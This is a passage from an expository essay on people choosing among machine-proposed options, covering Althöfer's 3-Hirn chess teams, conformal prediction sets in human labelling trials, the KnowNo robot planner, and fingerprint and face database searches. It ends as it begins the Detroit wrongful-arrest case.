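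Althöfer came to regard all three variants as examples of a *multiple-choice system*, in which programs compute a handful of candidate solutions and a person makes the final choice. He complained that in most such systems the best k solutions rarely differ enough to be real alternatives, as when a list offers a red Ferrari and then a red Ferrari with an ashtray. He and Walter Wenzel studied a fix that defines a distance between solutions and admits only sets in which every pair is at least a chosen distance d* apart. A larger d* gives more variety but includes solutions that score less well.

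He describes a route planner that offers three routes from Jena to Magdeburg. The first and third share most of their motorways and both take 2 hours 37 minutes. The second takes seven minutes longer but is 35 km shorter than the first. A driver who wants to save fuel could choose the second route, but would never see it if the program listed only the fastest ones. The example illustrates Song and colleagues' finding that near-duplicates make a list harder to use.

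### How a weaker player could help

To improve on two equally strong programs, Althöfer only had to pick the better move more often than a coin toss would when they disagreed. He could do that without being better at chess than either of them. Neither program's move is better on average in these cases, so always following one program should do about as well as choosing by coin toss. Althöfer tested coin tossing in 1988, and it scored 16.5 points in 32 games against the same two programs. A human choosing between a single program's top two moves has to be right more often than that, because the first move should usually be the better one.

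The human can also use disagreement between the programs to decide which positions to focus on. If a position has one best move and the two programs propose different moves, at least one of them is wrong. When they agree, the rule requires him to play their move, so he can't introduce an error, but he also can't correct one they share. This is why the programs need to be different as well as strong.

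To do better than a coin flip, the person choosing still needs some knowledge that the programs lack. Althöfer had a plan and knew whom he was playing. He steered towards complicated positions against people, who make mistakes in them, and avoided them against computers. In a 1992 match with Zugzwang, a program running on 256 processors, he kept the positions quiet and won 7.5–2.5. In the loss he annotated, the position opened up and Zugzwang outplayed him tactically. Althöfer credits two modest pawn moves, five moves apart, with starting the counterplay that rescued a very bad position in a 1994 tournament game. He thought most computers would have lost that position. That is plausible, but nobody played it out with the programs alone, and a blunder by his opponent helped him.

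Giving up the right to overrule both programs may also have helped. Althöfer found this hard to accept at first, but later it was a relief, because he stopped looking for his own moves and could think entirely about plans. He doubted that the restriction would suit grandmasters, who know enough to use computers in more sophisticated ways.

### Weak points in the evidence

The individual matches are too short to be strong evidence. With eight games, the standard error is roughly 100 rating points, so the 75-point gain in 1995 is consistent with no gain and also with the 200 points that Althöfer (2015) estimates overall in *Intelligent Game Play by Robots*. Pooling the 93 games in the table reduces the standard error to about 30 points, too small for luck to explain an average gain of around 200.

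Besides luck, another worry is that Althöfer was the chooser in every experiment and also picked the programs and reported the results. He predicted that other players of average club strength would add about as much, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Double Stockfish with CCC as Boss vs. Houdini 3 Match*. Program and human ratings may also be on slightly different scales.

In 1985 he also set both machines to unlimited analysis and stopped them when he saw fit, giving them longer in tactically difficult positions. Good timing could have strengthened the team even if he had chosen between their moves at random. So some of the 200 points, perhaps many of them, may not have come from choosing between moves.

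The obvious test was a match between the team and one of its own programs, with equal time for both. A German computer-chess magazine suggested one around 1998. Althöfer accepted and sent a proposal, but the magazine did not respond. He expected List-3-Hirn to win by about 6–2.

### Choosing between moves today

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated almost exactly Althöfer's rule, with software in place of the human. One partner was Maia, a network trained to imitate human players of about 1900 Elo. The other was Leela, which learned entirely by playing itself. When they agreed, the team played their move. When they differed, a "manager" chose. The opponent was Stockfish, a conventional engine, and each version of the team played 1,000 games. With partners of similar strength, the results were:

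| Player or manager | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Expert manager, looking one move deep | 47.8% |
| Expert manager, best result at any depth | 50.1% |
| Trained manager | 54.4% |
| Approximate oracle | 79.9% |

A manager that chose at random scored between Leela and Maia, as Althöfer's coin would suggest. The expert manager was another version of Stockfish, which scored the two proposed moves and chose the one it scored higher. Making it stronger hardly helped. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 94% by playing its own moves, but the team it managed scored not much more than 50%. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest this is probably because the expert scores each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when the remaining moves will come from Maia and Leela.

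The trained manager did better despite having less chess knowledge. Its input was the position without the proposed moves, and it was trained on game results to pick which partner to rely on in each kind of position. This supports the idea that a weaker player can usefully choose between the programs' moves if they know the programs well.

The gains shrank when one partner was much stronger. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia fixed and replaced Leela with better versions. Both the expert and the trained manager beat Leela alone at the smallest gap in strength, but neither did at the two larger gaps. The oracle still gained a lot, but it could simulate the opponent's replies, so no real player could match it. The weaker partner had few decisive contributions to make, and the managers could not find them. Althöfer's pairs were never more than 130 rating points apart, which may partly explain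 why his method worked. The study had no human choosers, so it doesn't show how well a person would do with today's engines.

After 3-Hirn, human-and-computer teams consistently won the "freestyle" tournaments of 2005–2008, which allowed any use of computers, even though engines were already stronger than any human. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared the quality of the teams' moves with that of programs from the same years, using the 2013 engine Stockfish 4 to evaluate both. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that best matched Stockfish's moves, but did slightly worse than the programs when measured by the size of their errors.

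Since then, software has taken over even the job of choosing between engines, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, argue that a person who intervenes in a far stronger engine's moves has more room to make them worse than to improve them, as comparing the errors introduced with the errors corrected would suggest. Few studies have tested this directly. Of the 84 groups of chess studies from 2023–2026 that they mapped, only seven examined complementarity.

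The best evidence from actual play comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any engine. They can also overrule the engine, so they have more freedom than Althöfer had. Players used to win games this way. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a position in which engines of the time ranked castling first, which kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn ending. Edwards played a rook move instead and won an ending that the engines could not predict.

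Such wins have nearly vanished with engines built on neural networks. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) shows that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished by August 2026, all as draws. The remaining games may include some wins, since a player with an advantage has reason to play on. The draws also don't prove that the humans add nothing, because both sides have a human and an engine. But if human choice were still worth close to 200 points, the better choosers should be winning some games. A forum thread, *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), discusses a trial tournament with preset, unbalanced openings meant to produce decisive results.

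Edwards thinks the main remaining hope for humans is slow manoeuvring in blocked positions, which is similar to the planning that Althöfer contributed. In one game of the 32nd final, he spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance a pawn one square. Forcing it forward another square would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He tried another way, and the game was drawn.

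## Image labelling: choosing from a calibrated set of labels

In 3-Hirn, Althöfer had one move to play when his two programs agreed and two to choose from when they differed, so the length of his list was a sign of how hard the position was. Similarly, a single image classifier, a program that gives pictures labels such as "dog" or "oven", can show one label when its top score is far ahead and several when it is not. *Conformal prediction*, which Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, decides where to cut the list so that it contains the right label in a stated share of cases, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

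### Building a prediction set

The method needs some images with known labels that the classifier did not train on.

1. For each of these calibration images, subtract from 1 the score that the classifier gave to the right label. The result is near 0 if the classifier did well and near 1 if it did badly.
2. Sort these n numbers. For a target coverage of 1 − α, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, round up to a whole number k, and take the kth smallest number as the threshold.
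3. For a new image, subtract each label's score from 1, and show every label for which the result is no larger than the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration images give the numbers 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.16, 0.28, 0.41, 0.63, 0.82 and 0.94, and the target is 80%. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth smallest number, 0.82. A label therefore passes if its score is at least 0.18.

| New image | Highest scores | Labels shown |
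|---|---|---|
| Sharp | dog 0.93, cat 0.04, bear 0.02 | dog |
| Blurred | dog 0.46, cat 0.31, bear 0.15 | dog, cat |
| Very blurred | dog 0.27, bear 0.24, cat 0.22, oven 0.19 | dog, bear, cat, oven |

If the scores add up to 1, a list can have at most five labels, because each must score at least 0.18. A list is empty when no label reaches 0.18, so some designers always include the top-scoring label.

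The 80% comes from an argument about ranks. The new image's number is unknown because its right label is unknown. But if the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, its number is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks among them. It falls in the lowest eight 80% of the time, and whenever it does, the right label passes the threshold. This holds for a bad classifier as well as a good one, but a bad classifier's threshold will be so lax that the lists are long. The target also determines how many images are needed. With nine images and a target of 95%, step 2 would require the tenth smallest of nine numbers, which doesn't exist, so the only safe course is to show every label.

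### What the guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over both new images and possible draws of calibration images, so the coverage of any one threshold may be higher or lower. The standard deviation of a threshold's actual coverage is about 12 percentage points with nine calibration images and about 1.3 points with 1,000.

The guarantee applies to the average over all images, not to the particular image on the screen. If half the images are sharp and their lists contain the right label 99% of the time, coverage for the blurred half can be as low as 61% while the average is still 80%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe the method as giving "personalized" uncertainty. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual image without assumptions about how the data arise. Designers can guarantee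 coverage separately for groups they name in advance, such as images from each hospital, but they need more calibration data.

The guarantee also lapses if new images no longer come from the same source as the calibration images, for example after someone replaces the camera, because the argument about ranks then fails. Some newer versions of the method give more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones, or move the threshold in response to observed errors.

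### Lists of varying length against lists of three

A prediction set varies in length, so it can use fewer labels than a fixed list of three and reach the same coverage. Its length can also show the person how uncertain the model is. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether people benefit from this in a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid participants, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. Each participant worked on one of three tasks and got either no help, the model's top three labels, or a prediction set. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured the coverage of the top-three lists on calibration data and used it as the target for the prediction sets.

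| Task | Possible labels | Top choice right | Coverage of top three | Coverage of prediction sets | Average length of sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names in Wikipedia sentences | 20 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

The photographs showed objects from awkward angles and stayed on the screen for 0.22 seconds. In the third task, participants had to say what kind of thing a name referred to, such as a politician or a sports team. In all three tasks, they could choose any label, including one not on the list.

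Prediction sets led to higher accuracy than lists of three on every task (one-sided p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008), although the sets contained the correct label slightly less often on the test data. Prediction sets also led to higher accuracy than no help on every task, while lists of three clearly did so on only two. On the Reddit comments, for which the paper gives exact figures, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with lists of three, each with a standard error of just over one percentage point. Prediction sets saved time only on the Wikipedia task. Reading a list takes time, and on the Reddit comments the people without help were the fastest.

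Much of the gain seems to come from lists with a single label, where people were most accurate. In a follow-up with 50 new participants, the researchers kept the same model and coverage target for the Reddit comments but used a less efficient version of the method. The average list grew from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on lists of any given length, but fewer lists had just one label. A one-label list is both short and a sign that the model is confident, so the trial can't separate the effects of length and confidence.

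These results compare participants only with each other. On the Reddit and Wikipedia tasks, the model's top choice was more accurate than the participants, even when they had prediction sets. It was right for 67.2% of the Reddit comments. On the photographs, people beat the model without help and did better still with prediction sets, so only this task showed complementarity. One likely reason for the difference is that the Reddit and Wikipedia models were trained on data from the same collections as the test questions, while the photograph model was not. The "right" emotion for a Reddit comment is also just the one the collection's annotators chose, so a model trained on their choices has an advantage in guessing it.

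To isolate the effect of list length, Cresswell and colleagues also hid the model's scores and its ranking of the labels. This kept participants from anchoring on the ranking, but it also held them back because they couldn't use it. When the right emotion was on a list of three, participants picked it at most 59% of the time, whereas the model's top choice was right in 71% of such cases.

Other evidence on prediction sets is mixed. In a 2024 trial by Zhang and colleagues, people labelled images by choosing from about 1,000 possible labels. On easy images, people shown prediction sets did no better than those shown the model's single best label or a fixed-length list, and sometimes did worse. Prediction sets had some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were short. Sets tend to be longer when there are so many possible labels, so Cresswell and colleagues'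 tasks, which had only 10 or 20, may have suited the method unusually well.

### Advising people or forbidding other choices

A prediction set can be advice, as in that trial, or the person can be required to choose from it. This requirement can help because it rules out many of the person's mistakes, although it also prevents them from choosing the correct label when the set omits it.

Suppose that someone looking at blurred pictures of dogs answers "dog" 60% of the time, "wolf" 30% and "cat" 10%. If the set contains only "dog" and "cat", and the person's remaining preferences keep their proportions, "dog" rises to 60/70, or 86%. When the set omits "dog", accuracy falls from 60% to zero. If C is coverage and s is the chance of picking the right label when it is in the set, then

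accuracy under the strict rule = C × s

Shortening the sets raises s and lowers C, so an intermediate length is usually best. That length need not correspond to a conventional coverage such as 95%, so Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez propose choosing the threshold that makes people most accurate.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) tested this with 2,751 participants, who gave 194,407 answers about noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. For each photograph, the researchers collected answers under every set that the classifier's ranking could produce, so they could calculate how accurate people would be at any threshold. Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. At well-chosen thresholds, people who had to pick from the set were more accurate than either. If 95% of the sets contain the right label, people have to pick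 it from more than 89% of the sets that contain it to beat the classifier.

The strict rule also beat a lenient one that let people pick a label from outside the set. Going outside the set helps only if the right label is missing and the person knows what it is, and most people can't tell when that is the case. Cresswell and colleagues' participants were free to go outside the prediction sets, and did so at about the sets' stated error rate. That match doesn't show that they rejected the right sets. If their choices to go outside were unrelated to the model's errors, about 92% of those choices on the Reddit task would have rejected a set that contained the right answer.

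This result may not carry over to experts. In the photograph study, the participants had only the picture that the classifier was given. A doctor who knows that a patient takes blood thinners has a better reason to choose a label outside the set, and a strict rule against doing so would prevent the doctor from using that knowledge.

### Harm to people who would have been right

A strict rule can raise average accuracy and still turn some right answers into wrong ones. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measure how often this happens. By their definition, a system causes *counterfactual harm* when a person who would have been right unaided is wrong with the system. This differs from an introduced error, where the model's answer was right and the person's final choice is wrong.

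Nobody can observe both answers, since a person who has labelled an image once can't come to it fresh. To get round this, the researchers assume that removing wrong labels from a set never makes a person go wrong who would otherwise have been right. Harm can then occur only when the set leaves out the right label. Its frequency is the share of cases in which

- the person's unaided answer was right, and
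- the set does not contain that answer.

Designers can count such cases from people's unaided answers before anyone uses the system.

That assumption is untestable because it concerns what the same person would have done in two situations. An experiment can test the weaker assumption that removing wrong labels never lowers people's *average* accuracy on an image. Under this assumption, some people can go from right to wrong as long as at least as many go from wrong to right. The number who go from wrong to right can't exceed the number who were wrong to begin with, so that number is also an upper limit on how many people are harmed.

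Suppose a person labels 760 of 1,000 images correctly unaided. The sets omit the right label for 50 images, 20 that the person would have got right and 30 that they would have got wrong. Under the stronger assumption, harm is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Under the weaker one, harm could also occur on other images, up to the number that the person got wrong unaided and whose sets contain the right label. That number is 240 − 30 = 210, so harm is between 2% and 23%. The researchers acknowledge that the range is often this unhelpfully wide.

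With the stronger assumption, a designer can cap the expected rate of harm in much the same way as conformal prediction sets coverage. Given n calibration answers, the designer picks the shortest sets for which

(harmful cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ cap

With 999 answers and a cap of 1%, up to nine may be harmful.

Straitouri and colleagues applied this to the noisy photographs with five classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 69% to 85%. Every system that removed any labels caused some harm, and the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy all exceeded a 1% cap on harm. They found the same conflict between accuracy and harm in the answers of the 2,751 participants. Whether to accept the extra harm is partly a moral question. The usual comparison of corrected and introduced errors lets one person's gain offset another's loss, whereas a cap limits harm to people who would have been right without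 the system, regardless of how many errors the system corrects. Like the accuracy formula, the cap treats all errors as equally serious.

### A set does not show which label is likelier

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set doesn't indicate which of its members are more credible. When a person has calibrated probabilities and no other information, the best decision is the option with the lowest expected loss. A prediction set alone supports several different decisions. In one of their examples, labels A, B and C are right in 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of cases, and a person sees the set {B, C} with a stated coverage of 95%.

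| How the person uses the set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Treats its members as equally likely | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives the set 95% and keeps the old proportions within it | 5% | 63% | 32% |

None of these is correct in general. Even the third, which looks reasonable, applies an average coverage to one case and assumes that the set carries no information about whether B or C is more likely. Someone with a record of past cases might find that C is usually right when this particular set appears, and could then use the set well. But a person who knew exactly how images relate to labels would not need the set.

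In Cresswell and colleagues' Reddit task, participants saw the message "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the labels for that comment. This wording was misleading because the method supports 92% only as an average across comments. The probability is probably higher than 92% for one-label sets and lower for long ones.

A calibrated set is useful to someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome. Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for a cautious person who knows only the set and its coverage, the best rule is to treat every member as possible and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Under this rule, a forager who photographs a leaf and gets the set {wild garlic, lily of the valley} should leave it alone, because lily of the valley is poisonous. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) makes a related case for acting on sets when the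 probabilities are uncertain and the outcome depends on the action taken. The rule is less useful to people labelling photographs, for whom one wrong label is usually as bad as another, because it gives no reason to prefer any member of the set when all errors are equally bad.

Another reply is that the probabilities Hullman and colleagues would prefer are hard to get. They acknowledge that the data needed to fully calibrate a classifier grows exponentially with the number of labels, while a prediction set needs only one threshold. Even good probabilities aren't enough when the person knows something the model doesn't, because a label to which the model gives a 70% probability may be more or less likely given what the person knows.

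Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez measure how people use a set of labels and pick the threshold that works best, without addressing how people ought to use the set. Hullman and colleagues reply that if nobody understands why such a threshold works, it may stop working after a small change in the task or the people. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study described different habits. Some chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set, others used the set to decide what to look for, and some seemed to favour labels that were similar to one in the set but not in it. Longer lists would affect these habits differently.

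The objection applies most strongly when the designer already has the scores and hides them. Showing the labels in ranked order would restore some of the missing information, but it would also introduce anchoring, which does the most harm in longer lists. A designer could test ordered and unordered sets at the same coverage.

### Rare labels and long lists

Average coverage can hide poor coverage of rare labels. If 95% of photographs show common plants and the lists include the correct label for 94% of those, overall coverage is about 90% even if the lists include the correct label for only 14% of the rare plants. The rare plants may be the ones that matter in botany, since many threatened species have only a handful of photographs. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) study this problem in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, using one collection with 1,081 plant species and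 another with 8,142 species of all kinds.

Setting a separate threshold for each species guarantees the same coverage for all of them, but by the rule in step 2, a target of 90% then needs at least nine calibration photographs of each species. Any species with fewer goes on every list, so the lists can run to hundreds of names, which is more than an amateur botanist will read.

Ding and colleagues offer two compromises. The first divides each label's score by how common the label is. Suppose the model gives a photograph a 30% chance of showing a plant that makes up 10% of all photographs, and a 2% chance of showing one that makes up 0.1%. The adjusted scores are 3 and 20, so the rare plant now ranks first. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this method achieves the highest possible coverage, averaged across species, for a given average list length. Multiplying the scores by an extra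 weight gives priority to chosen species, such as threatened ones.

The second compromise takes a weighted average of the common threshold and each species' own threshold. If the common threshold is 0.82 and a species' own threshold is 0.98, equal weights give 0.90, so the species needs a score of 0.10 to get on the list instead of the 0.18 required by the common threshold. The designer can adjust the weights to balance list length against coverage of rare species. The guaranteed overall coverage falls from 90% to 80%, although actual coverage stayed close to 90% in the researchers' tests.

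Both compromises make the lists longer or leave out more common species, because cutting the list by the plain probabilities gives the shortest lists for a given overall coverage. They also show the user many unlikely names, which is sensible only if the user can compare the plant with pictures of each candidate and rule most of them out. Including a rare species doesn't help if users always choose a familiar one instead.

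### Several people choosing from one set

Taking the majority answer from several people can also reduce errors, but some people will be poor at telling certain labels apart. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use the prediction set to decide whose answers to count for each image. Their method needs a record of how each person has labelled each kind of image.

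The method starts with everyone's first answer and drops anyone whose answer is not in the set. It then finds the label in the set that best explains the remaining answers, provisionally treats that label as correct, and keeps the people whose answers fit it with a probability above one half. Those people choose from the set, and the majority usually decides. Someone who often confuses dogs with wolves may therefore be kept when the set is {dog, cat} but not when it is {dog, wolf}.

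In simulations with real labels from two image collections, this selection was more accurate than choosing people at random or choosing those who agreed with the majority. The simulations assume that people make errors independently, and that removing options leaves their other preferences in the same proportions. The second assumption is at least roughly right. When Straitouri and colleagues compared accuracies predicted from a similar assumption with those of real people choosing from sets, the predictions were somewhat off but followed the same trend. The assumption of independent errors is more doubtful for blurred photographs, since the same blur is likely to mislead everyone.

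### From labels to actions

The same approach works for choosing actions, where there may be no single right answer and each choice affects the next. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a forest fire game on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire spreads at random from the other burning tiles.

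An AI agent trained on the game scores every burning tile, and the player may choose only tiles that score close enough to the best. A number ε between 0 and 1 sets how close. At ε = 0 the agent in effect plays alone, and at ε = 1 the player may choose any burning tile. Unlike a list of three, this kind of list depends on the gaps between scores. The player has no choice when one tile scores far above the rest, but can choose among several when their scores are nearly equal.

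The agent played much better than unaided people. At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, people whose choices the agent restricted still scored 29.65% better than people alone and 2.31% better than the agent alone, meaning that roughly 30% and 2% fewer tiles caught fire.

The improvement over the agent is small and probably a little overstated, because the researchers tried about 40 settings and reported the best one. But several neighbouring settings also beat the agent, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The researchers point out that a well-tuned system of this kind can never do worse on average than the person or the agent, since ε can always be set to 1 or 0. This is true of the best possible ε, but finding that value takes many rounds of play, and a hospital or a fire service can't run thousands of trial emergencies.

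Robots that plan with a language model aren't given a list of possible actions, so KnowNo, the system presented in *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023), has the model write one. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the model proposes a few actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model scores these options, and KnowNo uses conformal prediction, calibrated on earlier instructions with known right answers, to select which ones to keep. If exactly one action is kept, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

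With the threshold from the worked example, scores of 0.52 for the plastic bowl and 0.31 for the metal one would both pass, and the robot would ask the person which one to use. If the instruction had named the plastic bowl, that action might score 0.93 and the robot would go ahead without asking. If the right action passes 80% of the time and people always answer correctly, the robot does the right thing at least 80% of the time, because it takes the right action when no other passes and the person picks it out when others do.

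KnowNo asks for human help less often than a system that always shows a list. When only one action passes, the robot acts without asking, so the person can't override a right action but can't catch a wrong one either. The language models of 2023 are long out of date, but the rule works with any model that can score its own options. The main drawback is needless questions, which become common when the scores don't separate good actions from bad ones well. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) addresses this by giving the model worked examples of how to reason about ambiguous or unsafe instructions before it scores its options. *Explore until Confident* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to decide when a robot has seen enough of a building to stop searching and answer a question, such as whether someone left the stove on.

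## Fingerprints and faces: choosing from a database search's candidate list

The designer of an image-labelling system can tune its lists to contain the right label 95% of the time. Police who search a database of fingerprints or faces have no such assurance, because the person they want may not be in the database. If so, every candidate is wrong, however long the list is.

A fingerprint search starts from a *latent mark*, the partial and often smudged print that a finger leaves at a crime scene. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) compares the mark with stored prints from known people, scores each for similarity and lists the highest-scoring prints in order. An examiner then compares each candidate with the mark and decides whether the two come from the same finger (an identification), come from different fingers (an exclusion) or are too unclear to judge (inconclusive).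 Face searches work similarly, starting from a *probe image* such as a frame of surveillance video.

A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also contains more convincing look-alikes. Suppose one stored print in a million resembles a certain mark closely enough to fool an examiner. A search of 3,000 prints would have a 0.3% chance of finding such a look-alike, while a search of 50 million would find about 50. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) gives the example of the 2004 Madrid train bombings, after which the FBI wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The two prints were remarkably similar, and finding one that close took a search of tens of millions. Examiners should therefore demand a closer resemblance from a print found by a search than from one that police took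 from an existing suspect. At the time, Dror and Wertheim found no professional guidelines with this advice.

### A test on working fingerprint examiners

Dror and Wertheim tested whether the order of the list affects experts. Their 23 qualified examiners did not know they were in a study, because the lists arrived as part of their normal casework. The researchers searched 160 marks of medium or low quality against the prints of about 3,000 people, and kept 10 candidates for half of the marks and 20 for the rest. They inserted the matching print into about half of the lists, placing it first, near the top (second or third), near the bottom (eighth or fifteenth) or last. Different examiners got the same mark with the match in different places, or with no match. Each examiner had to reach a conclusion about every candidate print, which came to 2,400 comparisons per examiner and 55,200 in total.

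The match was on 1,832 lists, and the examiners failed to identify it on 502 of them (27.4%), calling it either an exclusion or inconclusive. (The report prints a total of 1,516 errors of all kinds, but the parts add up to 1,552. The percentages for each position do reproduce the 502.)

| Position of the matching print | Share missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 31.3% |
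| Last | 26.3% |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). In the accuracy formula's terms, the examiners kept a correct top candidate 74% of the time and found a match lower on the list 71% of the time. In the mathematical model, a strongly anchored person would show a much wider gap between these two rates.

The examiners spent the most time on the first print in the list, and quick comparisons missed more matches. Position mattered more when the comparison was quick. If the times in Dror and Wertheim's fitted formula are in seconds, the chance of missing a match after a 10-second look is 48% when the match is first on the list and 65% when it is lower. The gap closes at about two minutes and then slightly reverses, which helps to explain why position made no difference overall. This evidence is weaker than the table, because the researchers assigned the positions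 at random but the examiners chose how long to look. The matches they judged quickly at the top may have been easier or harder than those they judged quickly further down.

The examiners also made 49 false identifications, in which they matched a mark to the wrong print. In 37 of these, the examiner had called more than one print on the same list a match. Only one can be right, so the researchers treated these cases as probable clerical slips, such as double clicks, and repeated the analysis without them. The remaining 12 errors make up 0.02% of comparisons, or about one list in 300. The rate in real casework could be higher, because the study's database held only 3,000 people and the lists probably contained few close look-alikes.

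False identifications clustered at the top of the lists, with or without the probable slips. Some examiners picked a wrong print even though the true match was lower on the same list. All four cases on lists of 20 were among the probable slips, but some cases on lists of 10 remained after the researchers removed the slips. Dror and Wertheim conclude that position misled the examiners, since a better match was available. That inference is weak because they moved only the matching print in this experiment, so the wrong prints near the top were also the ones that AFIS had scored as most similar to the mark. An examiner who ignored position would probably make most false identifications there too.

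Two further experiments used new marks. In some lists the researchers stretched the range of the displayed scores, and in some they scrambled the order of the candidates.

| Experiment | Matches missed | False identifications | Effect of scrambling on misses | Effect of stretching scores on misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 502 of 1,832 (27.4%) | 49 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 | 304 of 1,224 (24.8%) | 31 | More misses | No clear effect |
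| 3 | 285 of 1,832 (15.6%) | 22 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Changing the scores had little overall effect on the examiners' conclusions, but the examiners may still have paid some attention to the scores. In the third experiment, they spent longer on candidates with higher scores. Scrambling the lists in the second experiment also roughly halved the average score shown beside the matching print, so the lower scores, rather than the new order, could have caused the extra misses.

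### How well people pick a face from a list

The Australian passport office searches its photographs for people who already hold a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used the same kind of search to build lists of eight similar faces from a database of over a million passport holders. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the faces and gave people 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say the applicant was not there.

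| Group | People | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly better than the staff who do this work daily. The task was hard partly because the photographs of adults were taken nearly ten years apart on average. Earlier experiments used look-alikes picked by hand from small collections, and participants made errors about 30% of the time, even with ten faces to choose from.

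Specialist examiners did better because they chose a wrong face less often, by about 20 percentage points when the applicant was on the list and 25 points when not. They missed the applicant about as often as the other groups. With only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is uncertain. The advantage may come from training or from natural ability, since individual passport staff's scores ranged from 20% to 85% and years in the job made no difference.

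One result suggests that a larger pool of similar people makes the choice harder. Participants were right about 52.3% of the non-white applicants and 48.1% of the white ones, although people usually find faces of their own ethnicity easier to match. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more potential look-alikes to choose from when the applicant was white. White and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but they had not set out to test it.

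Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that list length also matters. Both novices and experienced reviewers found the right person less often and picked more wrong people with lists of 100 faces than with shorter ones. People who found the right face usually did so quickly, and they tended to guess when their search failed.

### When the right answer is missing

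An examiner's leads can be mostly wrong if the culprit is seldom on the candidate list, even if her skill is the same for every list. Suppose she picks the culprit from 70% of the lists that include him and an innocent person from 30% of the lists that don't. For simplicity, suppose she never picks an innocent person when the culprit is present. If 60 of 100 lists include the culprit, she produces 42 right leads and 12 wrong ones. If only 20 do, she produces 14 right leads and 24 wrong ones. Her superiors cannot tell which case applies unless they know how often the database contains the people they are looking for.

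White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, so the correct answer for nearly every candidate list is that the applicant is not on it. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so a test in which half of the lists contain the applicant may make passport staff look better at catching fraud than they are.

Lay people often pick someone even when they may answer "none of them". In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people real surveillance images of two robbers, each with three presumably innocent candidates. For one robber 74% picked a candidate, and for the other 57% did.

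For the first robber, the researchers randomly gave the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the highest-scored candidate as more similar to the robber (4.2) than the lowest-scored one (3.2). Yet they picked the three about equally often (35%, 32% and 34%). For the second robber, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, and that candidate got 51% of the picks. Personal history seems to have influenced the choice more than the score did, but the comparison is rough because each half of the experiment used a single robber, and the 110 picks in the first half may have been too few to detect a moderate effect. Most participants also failed a check of what they remembered about the candidates.

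### From ninth place on a list to an arrest

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police later arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with it. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), written for Williams's lawyers, reconstructs the database search.

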